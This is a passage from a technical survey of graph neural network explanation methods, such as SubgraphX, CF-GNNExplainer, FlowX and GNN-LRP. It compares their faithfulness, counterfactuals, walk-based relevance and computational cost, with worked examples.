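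These gains show closer agreement with the known answer, but they are weaker evidence of faithfulness because the fidelity scores in the same experiments sometimes got worse. Consistency also doesn't prevent a code. If the model from the coloured graphs runs again on its green node, there are no red or blue nodes, and it selects the green node again. The score does not change, so Self-Denoising leaves the misleading explanation as it is.

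### Building the explanation in or adding it afterwards

Miao and colleagues give two good reasons not to explain an ordinary model after training. First, that model learned from complete graphs, so its output on a small subgraph may be a poor guide to what the subgraph contains. GSAT trains its classifier on thinned graphs, so small subgraphs are closer to its training data. Second, a trained explainer such as PGExplainer can overfit. On the mutagenic molecules, PGExplainer and GraphMask found good explanations in the first 5 to 10 passes through the data, then got worse while their training loss kept improving. A user who didn't already know the correct explanation would not know when to stop training.

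But an ordinary model has an advantage that the comparison of AUCs does not capture. Its weights are fixed before the explainer is applied, so the two cannot develop a code in which the choice of subgraph signals the label. An explainer can still exploit quirks that the model already has, or choose one red node out of many, but it cannot make the model treat a green node as a sign of "negative", as joint training can. GSAT's high AUCs also measure plausibility, and the comparison is between explanations of different models, since GSAT explains its own predictions and the other methods explain those of a separately trained GNN.

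The choice also depends on whether the model already exists. Fine-tuning a deployed GNN with GSAT produces a new model, whose explanations do not account for the old one's past decisions. For a new model whose task plausibly depends on a motif, a self-explaining design is reasonable if its explanations get the same tests as any others, with the extractor and classifier run together. One can also treat the pair as a single ordinary model and remove nodes or edges from its input. On a coloured graph with equal numbers of red and blue nodes, removing one red node would flip the prediction and reveal the evidence that the green node hides.

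## Searching for a connected subgraph or a decisive deletion

Removing one red node is decisive only when a graph is almost evenly balanced. More often, a prediction depends on several edges, and keeping the edges with the highest individual scores can miss edges that matter only in combination.

*Reinforced Causal Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a GIN that classifies a molecule as mutagenic. Given only one nitrogen–oxygen bond from an NO₂ group, the model assigns "mutagenic" a probability of 0.72. With both bonds, the probability is 0.95. A gradient method instead ranked a nitrogen–carbon bond highest. That bond often occurs next to NO₂, but alone it gives a probability of only 0.31, and adding a carbon–carbon bond raises this only to 0.35.

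Wang and colleagues therefore build the subgraph one edge at a time, adding the edge that helps most given those already chosen. Picking five of 26 bonds this way takes 120 model runs. Their RC-Explainer trains a small network to propose the next edge without testing every remaining edge.

Growing a subgraph from nothing can miss edges that matter only in combination, though. If the output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 when their edges are present and 0 otherwise, adding either edge alone leaves the output at 0, so nothing favors starting the search with either one.

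### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are edges and the winnings are the model's output. Add the edges to an empty graph in some order and note how much the output changes when edge $e$ arrives. The Shapley value of $e$ is the average of this change over all possible orders:

$$\varphi(e) = \sum_{S \subseteq E \setminus \{e\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{e\}) - f(S)\big]$$

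There are $n$ edges in total, and $S$ is the set already present when $e$ arrives. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the edges in $S$ come before $e$. For $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, there are only two orders:

| Order | Change when a arrives | Change when b arrives |
|---|---|---|
| a, then b | 0 | 1 |
| b, then a | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Occlusion gives each edge a score of 1, for a total of 2. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all edges and the output with none, which is 1 here.

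In the redundancy example, where either edge is enough, the Shapley values are also 1/2 and 1/2. Like Integrated Gradients, they don't show whether both edges are needed or either is enough. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two cases by treating the pair as a single player and subtracting from its value the value of each edge when the other is absent. This interaction is $1 - 0 - 0 = 1$ if both edges are needed and $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ if either is enough. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes other definitions of interaction, such as the Shapley Taylor and Faithful Shapley indices.

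GISExplainer starts at the target node and grows a connected subgraph. At each step it adds the edge that most increases the sum of the absolute values of the interactions inside the subgraph. A subgraph of ten edges has 1,024 subsets, so the method skips disconnected ones to save time. The score undervalues edges that act independently. In the four-neighbour example, every interaction on the logit is zero because the messages only add, so a score computed on the logit would be the same for $a$ and $d$. Xian and colleagues use the probability, which is a nonlinear function of the logit, so some interactions are nonzero even in this example.

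### SubgraphX

Exact Shapley values are out of reach for most graphs, since 26 bonds have 67 million subsets. In 2021, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, combined an approximation with a search over connected subgraphs. Their method, SubgraphX, worked from the whole graph downwards:

1. Start from the input graph, or from the computation graph if the prediction concerns a node.
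2. List the subgraphs that result from removing one node and its edges. If a removal splits the graph, keep the largest piece. To save time, consider only 12 nodes, those with either the fewest or the most edges.
3. Score these subgraphs, move to one of them, and repeat until the number of nodes is at or below a chosen stopping size.
4. Credit the score of this final subgraph to every removal that led to it, then start again from the top.
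5. After 20 rounds, return the final subgraph with the highest score.

The rule for choosing a removal comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique known from programs that play Go. The search picks the removal $j$ with the largest value of

$$Q_j + \lambda R_j \frac{\sqrt{\sum_k C_k}}{1 + C_j}$$

$Q_j$ is the average final score of the earlier rounds that used this removal, $R_j$ is the score of the subgraph that the removal immediately produces, and $C_j$ is the number of times the search has chosen the removal. The constant $\lambda$, set to 5 or 10, controls how strongly the search favours removals it has rarely tried. In a subgraph that the search has never visited, all the counts are zero and the formula equals zero for every option, so the choice is arbitrary. With only 20 rounds, many choices are arbitrary for this reason.

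SubgraphX scores a candidate subgraph by estimating its Shapley value, treating the candidate as one player and each remaining node as a separate player. The Shapley value averages the candidate's contribution over different sets of other nodes, from none of them, which tests whether the candidate is sufficient, to all of them, which tests whether it is necessary.

Two approximations made this computation practical. For a network with $L$ layers, the method treats only nodes within $L$ hops of the candidate as players and blanks all others throughout. It then averages over 100 random sets of players instead of all possible sets, running the model twice for each. The restriction to $L$ hops is not exact, because information from two nodes up to $2L$ hops apart can meet at a node between them.

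SubgraphX removes a node by setting its features to zero and leaves its edges in place. This differs from structural deletion and message suppression because the node still counts toward its neighbours' degrees and can still pass on information it receives from them.

Yuan and colleagues measured the time per graph on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, from a dataset on which compounds pass from the blood into the brain. Fidelity here is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the explanation:

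| Method | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| The same search, all nodes as players, 1,000 samples | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

Without sampling, the search took more than ten hours, so the local approximation saved a great deal of time with no visible loss of fidelity. The comparison with GNNExplainer and PGExplainer is less convincing. The test blanks the features of the explanation's nodes, as SubgraphX does when it calculates its own scores, but the other two explainers produce edge masks, which Yuan and colleagues had to convert into sets of nodes.

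The choice of which nodes to try removing also affected fidelity and running time. Trying those with the fewest edges gave a fidelity of 0.66 in 107 seconds, while trying those with the most edges gave 0.61 in 22 seconds.

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses SubgraphX as a component to find the subgraph that supports a prediction, then deletes edges inside that subgraph to weaken the prediction.

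### The fewest deletions that change the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the prediction. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2021) searches for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes a node's predicted class. Unlike GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, it does not require the user to choose the explanation's size in advance.

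CF-GNNExplainer keeps an adjustable number for each edge, passes it through a sigmoid and deletes the edge if the result is below 0.5. It then recomputes the node degrees, so this is structural deletion. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss

$$L = \mathbf{1}[\text{class unchanged}]\,\log P_\Phi(\hat{y} \mid \bar{G}) + \beta\,(\text{number of edges deleted})$$

where $\bar{G}$ is the graph after the deletions. The first term pushes the probability of the original class down and vanishes once the class has changed. The second discourages unnecessary deletions.

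The loss only guides the search, because minimising it completely would not return a counterfactual. The intact graph's loss is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero, while any successful deletion has a positive loss. In the four-neighbour example with $\beta = 0.5$, the loss is −0.127 for the intact graph and 1 after deleting $a$ and $b$. The method finds counterfactuals by checking the predicted class in each of its 500 rounds and recording every deletion that changes it. It returns the smallest deletion it recorded, but a smaller one may exist.

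Lucic and colleagues tested it on a three-layer GCN and the graphs with planted motifs. They also deleted GNNExplainer's subgraphs, trying six sizes for each dataset:

| Dataset | Nodes whose class changed | Edges deleted on average | Deletions entirely inside the motif | Nodes changed by deleting GNNExplainer's subgraph, best size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 79% | 2.09 | 94% | 45% |
| Tree-Grid | 93% | 1.47 | 96% | 65% |
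| BA-Shapes | 61% | 2.39 | 96% | 19% |

GNNExplainer was not designed for this task, as Lucic and colleagues acknowledge. Its low scores mean that the edges that preserve a prediction are often not the ones whose removal changes it.

The success rates depend heavily on the trained model. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, CF-GNNExplainer changed the predicted class of every BA-Shapes node but only 39% of the Tree-Cycles nodes. It also changed the predicted class of every Cora node, but many of the deletions it found contained a smaller deletion that would also have worked, since only about 7% of the subsets of the deleted edges left the prediction unchanged. The 7% figure covers all the deletions found during the search, not just the smallest.

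### When a sufficient subgraph and a decisive deletion differ

In the four-neighbour example, either $a$ or $b$ alone is enough to keep the positive class, but reversing the prediction takes two deletions. Deleting $a$ lowers the logit to 0, the decision boundary, and deleting $b$ as well lowers it to −1. A counterfactual search therefore needs a rule for ties, because deleting $a$ is enough if a tie counts as a change.

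When extra edges never count against the class, a deletion changes the class exactly when it removes at least one edge from every sufficient subgraph. If either of two intact NO₂ groups makes a molecule toxic, one whole group is a sufficient explanation, while the smallest decisive deletion takes one bond from each group. If the class depends on a single six-edge cycle, the sufficient explanation has all six edges, but deleting any one of them is decisive. A reader who saw only that edge would not learn that the class depends on a cycle.

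Sometimes no deletion changes the prediction. For example, a model may predict "harmless" whenever it finds no evidence of toxicity, and removing bonds from a harmless molecule may not create any. *ATEX-CF* (2026) notes that deletion-only methods still dominate this research, and that adding edges helps when deletion fails. The comparative study describes a drug-interaction network where a model predicts that two drugs are safe together. A useful counterfactual might be that the prediction would change if one of them also interacted with a third drug. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) changes node features as well as edges.

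Allowing edge additions greatly increases the number of successes. In the comparative study, CF², which only deletes edges, changed the class of 22% of molecules and 1% of tweets. D4Explainer, which can also add edges, reached 90% and 82%, but it took 7 to 9 seconds per graph, and its longest training run lasted almost 31 hours.

More freedom to edit the graph also makes it easier to change a prediction in ways that explain little about it. An exhaustive search over up to two additions and two deletions changed the class of every graph with a planted motif, usually with a single edit. But only 24% to 65% of its edits, depending on the dataset, touched the motif that determined the class. Such edits resemble adversarial attacks, which also look for small changes that alter the output. Lucic and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the purpose is to explain the model or to fool it, so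 they can't be told apart from the edit alone. A small counterfactual shows that the model is sensitive to a particular change, but not necessarily what the original prediction was based on.

### Using message flows to propose candidates

Newer methods try to reduce the number of subgraphs the model has to evaluate. *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first weakens the message on each edge in each layer, one at a time, then runs the rest of the network and records how far the logit moves in either direction. It keeps the top 20% of these message flows, and the edges that carry them form a key subgraph.

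FSX then scores the nodes of the key subgraph with a variant of the Shapley value. It multiplies the model's output on a group of nodes by a factor that grows with the importance of the flows inside the group. It also gives more weight to nodes that join the group when many important flows are present. As a result, the scores do not add up to the output, unlike ordinary Shapley values. If two nodes matter only together and an important edge connects them, each gets more than half of their joint value.

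In the first stage, Feng and colleagues' algorithm runs the model once for each directed edge in each layer, although they describe this stage as a single forward pass. A molecule with 26 bonds has 52 directed edges, so a three-layer network needs 157 runs, including one on the intact graph. The second stage uses 100 random orders, which adds 1,000 runs if the key subgraph has ten atoms.

The key subgraph might not be small. In this molecule, the top 20% is 31 flows, and each bond carries six flows, so the 31 could fall on as few as six bonds or on all 26. The subgraph also need not be connected. On four datasets with a GIN, Feng and colleagues report higher fidelity and a shorter run time than four other explainers, but SubgraphX was not among them.

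### Letting the user weigh several measures

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* lets the user assign weights to three properties:

- Fidelity is the harmonic mean of two quantities: how much the probability changes without the subgraph, and how closely the subgraph alone reproduces it.
- Interpretability measures how well the subgraph matches a list of familiar motifs, with more credit for motifs that are typical of the predicted class.
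- Stability measures how similar the subgraph is to the explanations of slightly altered copies of the graph.

The search adds one node at a time, up to a maximum number of edges. It runs first on the original graph and ten altered copies, using fidelity and interpretability as criteria, then again on the original with stability as a third criterion.

The results against SubgraphX were mixed. The new method had higher fidelity on MUTAG, by a clear margin with limits of 8 to 12 edges. On BA-2Motifs, SubgraphX was better with limits of 6 and 8 edges but worse with 10 and 12. Its fidelity there fell from 0.8 to 0.6 as the limit rose from 6 to 12, which the paper attributes to edges that SubgraphX keeps only because the limit allows them. SubgraphX was better on BAMultiShapes, and the difference on a protein dataset was within the noise.

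The new method was 1.9 to 3.9 times faster than SubgraphX on MUTAG and at least 11.6 times faster on BA-2Motifs. Its advantage was greatest for small explanations, because it builds them up while SubgraphX prunes down to them from a larger graph.

The weights need to be chosen carefully. Interpretability is a form of plausibility, and giving it more weight lowered fidelity on MUTAG. On BA-2Motifs, fidelity and interpretability rose together because the motif list contained exactly the two shapes that determine the class. By default, fidelity has ten times the weight of interpretability, but it contributes more than 20 times as much to the score because the two measures have different scales. The stability weight made almost no difference on MUTAG. Because the method adds up the weighted measures, some good compromises between them can't be reached with any choice of weights.

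### Deleting groups of edges

*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeExplainer, which looks for joint effects by deleting whole groups of edges. The method divides the graph into separate clusters around the nodes with the most edges. It keeps splitting a cluster in two as long as the edge-to-node ratios of the halves add up to more than that of the whole. It then deletes each cluster and each edge between clusters, and keeps those whose removal lowers the logit by more than removing a single edge does on average.

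This takes few model runs, but the clusters depend only on the graph, not on what the model has learned. An NO₂ group that forms a cluster stays whole, because its ratio is 2/3 and any split gives at most 1/2. A ring of six carbon atoms has a ratio of 1, but cutting it into two chains of three gives $2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3$, so the method would split the ring. SeeExplainer may therefore never test a complete ring as a unit, even if the model responds to complete rings.

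Chen and colleagues measure fidelity as how much the output falls when the explanation is removed, minus how much it falls when only the explanation is kept. With a GIN on the 4,337 molecules of Mutagenicity, SeeExplainer scored 78.6, compared with 55.6 for EiG-Search, the next best method. SeeExplainer came first on all ten datasets with both architectures.

These comparisons probably overstate SeeExplainer's advantage. The reported scores are averages over explanations that leave out 50% to 90% of the graph, but SeeExplainer returns one subgraph whose size the user cannot set. Its fidelity is nearly the same at every level, which suggests that the size limits did not affect it. The paper does not report how large its explanations were, although size strongly affects the score. An explanation containing the whole graph would score very high, because keeping it preserves the full input and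 removing it leaves no graph.

### Cost in model runs

The table shows each method applied to a three-layer network and a molecule with 25 atoms and 26 bonds. CF-GNNExplainer was designed for node predictions, but its number of rounds does not depend on the graph.

| Method | Question it answers | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | How much does the output change without this bond? | 27 |
| Exact Shapley values | What is each bond's average contribution over all orders? | 67 million |
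| Adding the best bond five times | Which bond helps most, given those already chosen? | 120 |
| GISExplainer | Which connected edges interact most strongly? | up to 1,024 to score one ten-edge candidate |
| SubgraphX | Which connected group of atoms contributes most on average? | up to 48,000 per round when pruning to five atoms |
| CF-GNNExplainer | Which few deletions change the class? | 500 rounds, each with a forward and a backward run |
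| FSX | Which atoms support the most sensitive messages? | about 1,160 with ten atoms in the key subgraph |
| Weighted measures | Which subgraph best fits the user's priorities? | two per candidate, over 12 searches |
| SeeExplainer | Which clusters and linking bonds matter more than an average bond? | at most 52 |

The figure for SubgraphX comes from 20 removals, with 12 candidates at each removal and 200 runs per candidate. Reusing scores from earlier rounds reduces the total, and a GPU can process many runs at once, so the time taken is not proportional to the number of runs. Testing the final subgraph takes only two runs, one on the subgraph alone and one on the graph without it.

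## Measuring how much influence a path carries across layers

Explanatory subgraphs and edge scores show which parts of a graph matter to a prediction, but not the routes information took to the output. *FlowX* (Gui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a traffic jam at a crossroads where two roads lead in, two lead out, and all four get high scores. An engineer planning an overpass needs to know which exit the traffic from each incoming road takes, but the edge scores are the same whichever exit it takes.

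An edge score also merges the edge's copies in different layers, as the row $p - q - v$ showed. Scoring each copy separately fixes this but does not solve the traffic problem. Both incoming roads would score highly in the first layer and both outgoing roads in the second, but the scores would not show which incoming road pairs with which outgoing road.

### Two routes that nearly cancel

In a small example network of genes, $u$ sends messages to $a$ and $b$, $a$ activates $v$, and $b$ suppresses $v$. A two-layer GNN multiplies the messages from $u$ by 1, the message from $a$ to $v$ by 3 and the message from $b$ to $v$ by −2. Each node only adds its incoming messages, without using its own vector. Only $u$ has a nonzero feature, which is 1, so the logit at $v$ is $3 - 2 = 1$.

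A method that scores input nodes gives $u$ a score of 1. This total is correct, but it doesn't show the two strong routes with opposite effects on the logit. Deleting the edge from $a$ to $v$ lowers the logit from 1 to −2 and changes the predicted class.

Edge scores show the conflict here because each edge lies on only one route, but they can obscure it when routes share an edge. Suppose we add a third layer and a node $t$ that sends its message to $u$, and $t$ holds the feature instead of $u$. The edge from $t$ to $u$ then has an occlusion score of only 1, because deleting it removes both the +3 and the −2.

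The routes' contributions can have opposite signs only because this GNN treats edge types differently. In a linear GNN with one weight matrix per layer and unweighted edges, every walk from $u$ to $v$ contributes the same amount.

### Splitting the output of a linear network into walks

In a linear network without biases, the output is the sum of each input's features multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to them. The features of $u$ can reach the output only through node copies in layer 1, then through copies in layer 2, and so on. By the chain rule, the derivative is therefore a sum over all routes, with one product of derivatives per route:

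$$\frac{\partial z_v}{\partial x_u} = \sum_{\pi:\, u \to v}\ \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial h_{j_l}^{(l)}}{\partial h_{j_{l-1}}^{(l-1)}}$$

Here $\pi = (j_0, j_1, \ldots, j_L)$ is a walk with $j_0 = u$ and $j_L = v$. Multiplying by the features and adding up over all inputs gives

$$z_v = \sum_{\pi} C(\pi), \qquad C(\pi) = \Big[\prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{\partial h_{j_l}^{(l)}}{\partial h_{j_{l-1}}^{(l-1)}}\Big]\, x_{j_0}$$

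In the gene example, $C(u,a,v) = 3$ and $C(u,b,v) = -2$. In the row of three nodes with every feature equal to 1, each of the five walks contributes 1 and the output is 5.

He and colleagues use this decomposition to score one layer's copy of an edge. If $\omega_{ij}^{(l)}$ is the weight on the copy of edge $(i,j)$ in layer $l$, its score is

$$C^{(l)}(i,j) = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial \omega_{ij}^{(l)}} = \frac{\partial z_v}{\partial h_j^{(l)}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_j^{(l)}}{\partial h_i^{(l-1)}} \cdot h_i^{(l-1)}$$

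The last factor contains everything that reached $i$ in earlier layers, and the first covers every route from $j$ to the output. Each walk crosses exactly one edge copy per layer, so the scores in any single layer add up to the output. The row of three nodes shows this:

| Layer | Scores of the edge copies | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p→q 1, q→q 1, v→q 1, q→v 1, v→v 1 | 5 |
| 2 | q→v 3, v→v 2 | 5 |

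In a linear network, layerwise gradients equal layerwise occlusion scores. No walk crosses a layer's copy of an edge twice, so the output is a straight-line function of that copy's weight, and its slope equals the change from deleting the copy. The whole edge between $q$ and $v$ had a gradient of 5 and an occlusion score of 4. Its three copies have scores of 1, 1 and 3, which add up to the gradient.

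Deleting several edge copies in the same layer changes the output by exactly the sum of their scores, but this doesn't always hold for copies in different layers. The first-layer copy of v→q and the second-layer copy of q→v have scores of 1 and 3, but deleting both lowers the output by 3 rather than 4, because the only walk through the first-layer copy also passes through the second-layer one.

### What changes with ReLU

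Deleting an edge can switch ReLU neurons on or off, so the output is no longer a straight-line function of each weight. A neuron that is off also has a gradient of zero, which hides any effect its edges would have if it were on. He and colleagues therefore prove only a statement about averages. If every ReLU is on with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the others, then

$$\mathbb{E}[z_v] = \rho^{L-1} \sum_{(i,j)} \tilde{C}^{(l)}(i,j)$$

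where $\tilde{C}$ is the score in the same network with its ReLUs taken out. The paper prints the exponent as $L$, but in its setup the last layer has no ReLU. The slip does not affect the ranking of edges.

The independence assumption is very restrictive because neurons in a real network switch on in response to shared messages. An average over hypothetical activation patterns also may not hold for a particular prediction.

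Layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion agree more closely in trained networks than the theory requires. He and colleagues report very high cosine similarity between the two in every layer of the four-layer ReLU network that predicts the distance from an infection. They made the same comparison for GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on eight real datasets, and concluded that it supports the linear result. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, though, so small scores could still disagree. Some of the models were also inaccurate. On Wisconsin, a small network of web pages, the GIN models classified only 27% to 45% of the nodes correctly.

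Where the agreement holds, one forward and one backward pass can replace the 157 model runs that layerwise occlusion needs for a three-layer network on the 26-bond molecule.

### GNN-LRP: a score for each walk

A layerwise score still adds up all the walks that cross one edge copy. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which scores every walk separately. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back layer by layer, giving each neuron a share based on its contribution.

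For a GCN, let capital letters stand for nodes and small letters for the neurons inside them. The rule is

$$R_{jKL\ldots} = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{s_{jk}}{\sum_i s_{ik}}\; R_{kL\ldots}, \qquad s_{jk} = \lambda_{JK}\, h_j\, \big(w_{jk} + \gamma \max(0, w_{jk})\big)$$

$R_{kL\ldots}$ is the relevance already propagated back to neuron $k$ along the later part of the walk. The term $s_{jk}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to neuron $k$, which is the product of the edge weight $\lambda_{JK}$, neuron $j$'s activation $h_j$, and the $\gamma$-adjusted learned weight between the two neurons. The fraction is neuron $j$'s share of everything that neuron $k$ received, so $i$ runs over the neurons of all nodes that send to $K$. Ordinary LRP would now sum over the nodes $K$, but GNN-LRP skips this sum to keep the relevance of each walk separate.

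The parameter $\gamma$ enlarges positive weights and leaves negative ones alone. A rule of the same form covers networks with several kinds of edge, so it applies to the gene example:

| $\gamma$ in the last layer | Relevance of (u, a, v) | Relevance of (u, b, v) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −2 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| very large | 1 | 0 |

The two numbers always add up to the logit, but only $\gamma = 0$ gives the changes that deleting each route would cause. With a very large $\gamma$, the suppressing route vanishes from the explanation, although deleting it would raise the logit from 1 to 3.

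Schnake and colleagues still recommend a positive $\gamma$ for most networks because gradients become noisy in deep ones, which makes GNN-GI, their version with $\gamma = 0$, noisy too. GNN-GI gave visibly noisier explanations on VGG-16, an image classifier that they treat as a GNN on a grid of pixels.

### What a walk's relevance means

Schnake and colleagues prove that the output of a ReLU network without biases is a piecewise polynomial in the edge weights, and that each term is a product of as many weights as the network has layers. The output of the row of three nodes, $1 + 2\omega_2 + \omega_1\omega_2 + \omega_2^2$, fits this pattern once each node's arrow to itself also gets a weight. It then has five terms, one for each walk. Under GNN-GI, a walk's relevance is the value of its term, with every ReLU held in the state it had for the original input.

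A walk also shows in which layer information crossed each edge. In a three-layer network, $(v,v,q,v)$ and $(v,q,v,v)$ use the same edges, but the exchange with $q$ happens in layers 2 and 3 in the first walk and in layers 1 and 2 in the second.

Schnake and colleagues applied GNN-LRP to a two-layer GCN that classifies the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure. A model that only adds up single words counted "like" as positive even after "didn't", whereas the GCN's walks showed that it combined the two words correctly. The walks also exposed a bias in the GCN, which treated the name "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative.

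To measure quality, they added nodes to an empty graph in the order that each explanation predicted would raise the output fastest. In a second test, they removed nodes in the order predicted to change the output least. The score is the average output, or the average change in it, along the way. The synthetic task is to tell two kinds of random graph apart:

| Test | GNN-LRP | GNN-GI | GNNExplainer | Random order |
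|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding nodes, synthetic graphs, GIN (higher is better) | 3.92 | 3.23 | 3.81 | 1.39 |
| Adding nodes, sentences, GCN (higher is better) | 20.05 | 19.95 | 20.23 | 15.27 |
| Removing nodes, synthetic graphs, GIN (lower is better) | 2.85 | 3.22 | 3.05 | 4.89 |
| Removing nodes, sentences, GCN (lower is better) | 20.12 | 20.72 | 20.37 | 22.89 |

GNN-LRP came first in most of the tests, but its lead over GNNExplainer was small, and GNNExplainer did better on the test that added words to sentences. More importantly, the tests use only the total relevance inside each set of nodes, so they do not check paths. Two explanations with the same totals would get the same score even if they showed information moving in a different order.

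A complete explanation needs one forward and one backward pass per walk, so the six-layer network with four neighbours per node needs 15,625 of each. Finding only the strongest walks is a separate search problem.

### Scoring a subgraph by adding up its walks

Walk relevance also gives a score for any subgraph $S$, namely the total relevance of the walks that never leave it:

$$R^{S} = \sum_{\pi \subseteq S} R(\pi)$$

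In the gene example, the nodes $\{u,a,v\}$ score 3, $\{u,b,v\}$ score −2 and the whole graph scores 1. In a linear network with $\gamma = 0$, a subgraph's score equals the output it would produce on its own, so the score measures sufficiency.

Adding up the walks one by one becomes impractical because even five nodes and seven layers allow up to 390,625 walks. In *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022) avoid listing every walk by summing relevance after each layer. A walk's relevance is a product with one factor per layer, like the probability of a path through a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the one before. Sum-product message passing, an algorithm from probability theory, therefore applies, even though relevance can be negative. Its "messages" are partial sums of relevance, not the GNN's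 own messages.

To score $\{q,v\}$ in the row of three nodes, start with a value of 1 at $v$ in the last layer. One layer back, $q$ and $v$ each get 1, because both send to $v$. Another layer back, each gets $1 + 1 = 2$, because each sends to both. The total is 4, which is the sum over the four walks that avoid $p$. The same procedure in the general case is

$$r^{(l,m)} = \sum_{m' \in S} T^{\,l,m,m'}\, r^{(l+1,m')}$$

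where $r^{(l,m)}$ holds the relevance at node $m$ in layer $l$, and $T$ holds the shares from the GNN-LRP rule. The cost grows with $L|S|^2$ instead of $|S|^L$. For five-node subgraphs in a seven-layer GIN, the time fell from 142 seconds to 9.8 milliseconds, with the same result.

Xiong and colleagues also adapt the score to measure necessity. They include walks that are partly outside the subgraph, but multiply a walk's relevance by $\alpha$ for each step outside. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the original score. With $\alpha = 1$, every walk that touches the subgraph counts in full, and in a linear network the score equals the fall in the output when the subgraph's nodes are removed. Node $a$ alone scores 0 with $\alpha = 0$ and 3 with $\alpha = 1$.

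On BA-2Motifs, where the graph outside the motif is random, the method found the motif best with $\alpha$ near 0. On molecules and sentences, the best value varied with the test, and there is no established way to choose it in advance.

### FlowX: measuring walks by removing edges

GNN-LRP gets its scores from the network's weights and activations, without removing anything. Gui and colleagues wanted scores based on removal and on the Shapley value, with each walk as a player. They call a walk a message flow. The difficulty is that nobody can remove a single flow, because blocking an edge copy blocks every flow that crosses it. FlowX therefore works as follows:

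1. Put all the edge copies in a random order and remove them one at a time.
2. After each removal, divide the change in the output equally among the flows that this removal has just blocked.
3. Continue until no edge copies are left, so that every flow has received one share.
4. Repeat with new random orders, 50 in total, and average.

The equal division can make the scores differ from the routes' true values. In the three-layer gene example, both routes start with the edge from $t$ to $u$. If that edge is the first of the five to be removed, the output falls by 1 and each route gets 0.5. In every other order, the routes get their true values of 3 and −2. The expected scores are therefore 2.5 and −1.5.

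The method also needs a lot of computation. On the molecule with 26 bonds, 50 orderings of the 156 edge copies take 7,800 runs, although a GPU can process many at once.

Two further versions of FlowX learn how much weight to give the change at each removal step. One is trained for sufficiency, so that keeping the highest-scoring edge copies preserves the prediction, and the other for necessity, so that removing them changes it. With GIN models on nine datasets, the necessity version had the highest fidelity. The sufficiency version beat most methods on nearly all datasets, but RC-Explainer did better on sentences.

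Gui and colleagues also tested whether flows are a better unit than edges by training FlowMask, which uses GNNExplainer's objective but learns one number per flow. FlowMask clearly beat GNNExplainer on seven of the nine datasets for necessity and six for sufficiency. These results do not isolate the benefit of flows, because FlowMask also gives each layer its own edge mask, while GNNExplainer uses one mask for all layers. Comparing FlowMask with a layerwise edge mask would be fairer.

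The BA-Traffic dataset tests routes more directly. Each graph has 20 nodes, and cars and bicycles cross the busiest node along known routes. The GNN predicts which type of vehicle has more routes. Explainers that score flows could leave out a larger share of their candidates than explainers that score edges and still cover every true route. But part of this advantage comes from the measure. A graph has many more flows than edges, so three correct flows are a much smaller share of the candidates than the edges that make them up.

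### A normalised measure of relevance

The total relevance that a propagation rule hands out can grow or shrink from layer to layer, which makes scores in different layers hard to compare. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures*, require the relevance of all walks to add up to 1. They then treat it like a probability that can be negative:

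$$R(n_0, \ldots, n_L) = \Big[\prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l)\Big]\, R(n_L)$$

Here $n_l$ is the neuron that the walk visits in layer $l$. Summing over the other layers gives the relevance of any neuron, or of any combination of neurons in different layers. One can also compute the fraction of the relevance passing through one neuron that came through another. In the gene example, the fraction of $v$'s relevance that came through $a$ is 3, or 300%, so these fractions cannot be read as ordinary percentages.

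The main change is that the user first defines the quantity of interest, and the sum-product algorithm for computing it follows from that definition. Earlier LRP methods defined the procedure without specifying what it measured. The framework assumes that the contributions to each neuron have a positive sum, so contributions such as +2 and −3 require some adjustment.

In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the relevance of pairs of neurons had a correlation of 0.947 with the joint effect of removing them, compared with 0.457 for the sum of the two neurons' ordinary LRP scores. For groups of three, the correlations were 0.447 and 0.010. None of the paper's experiments used a GNN.

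Xiong and colleagues also trained a network on sequences of 100 steps in which only step 80 determined the answer. Normalised relevance was highest at step 80, while unnormalised relevance grew enormously toward the earliest steps. However, they used a propagation rule that does not conserve total relevance. Most common LRP rules are already close to normalised, so normalising would usually help less.

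### Where the split is open to dispute

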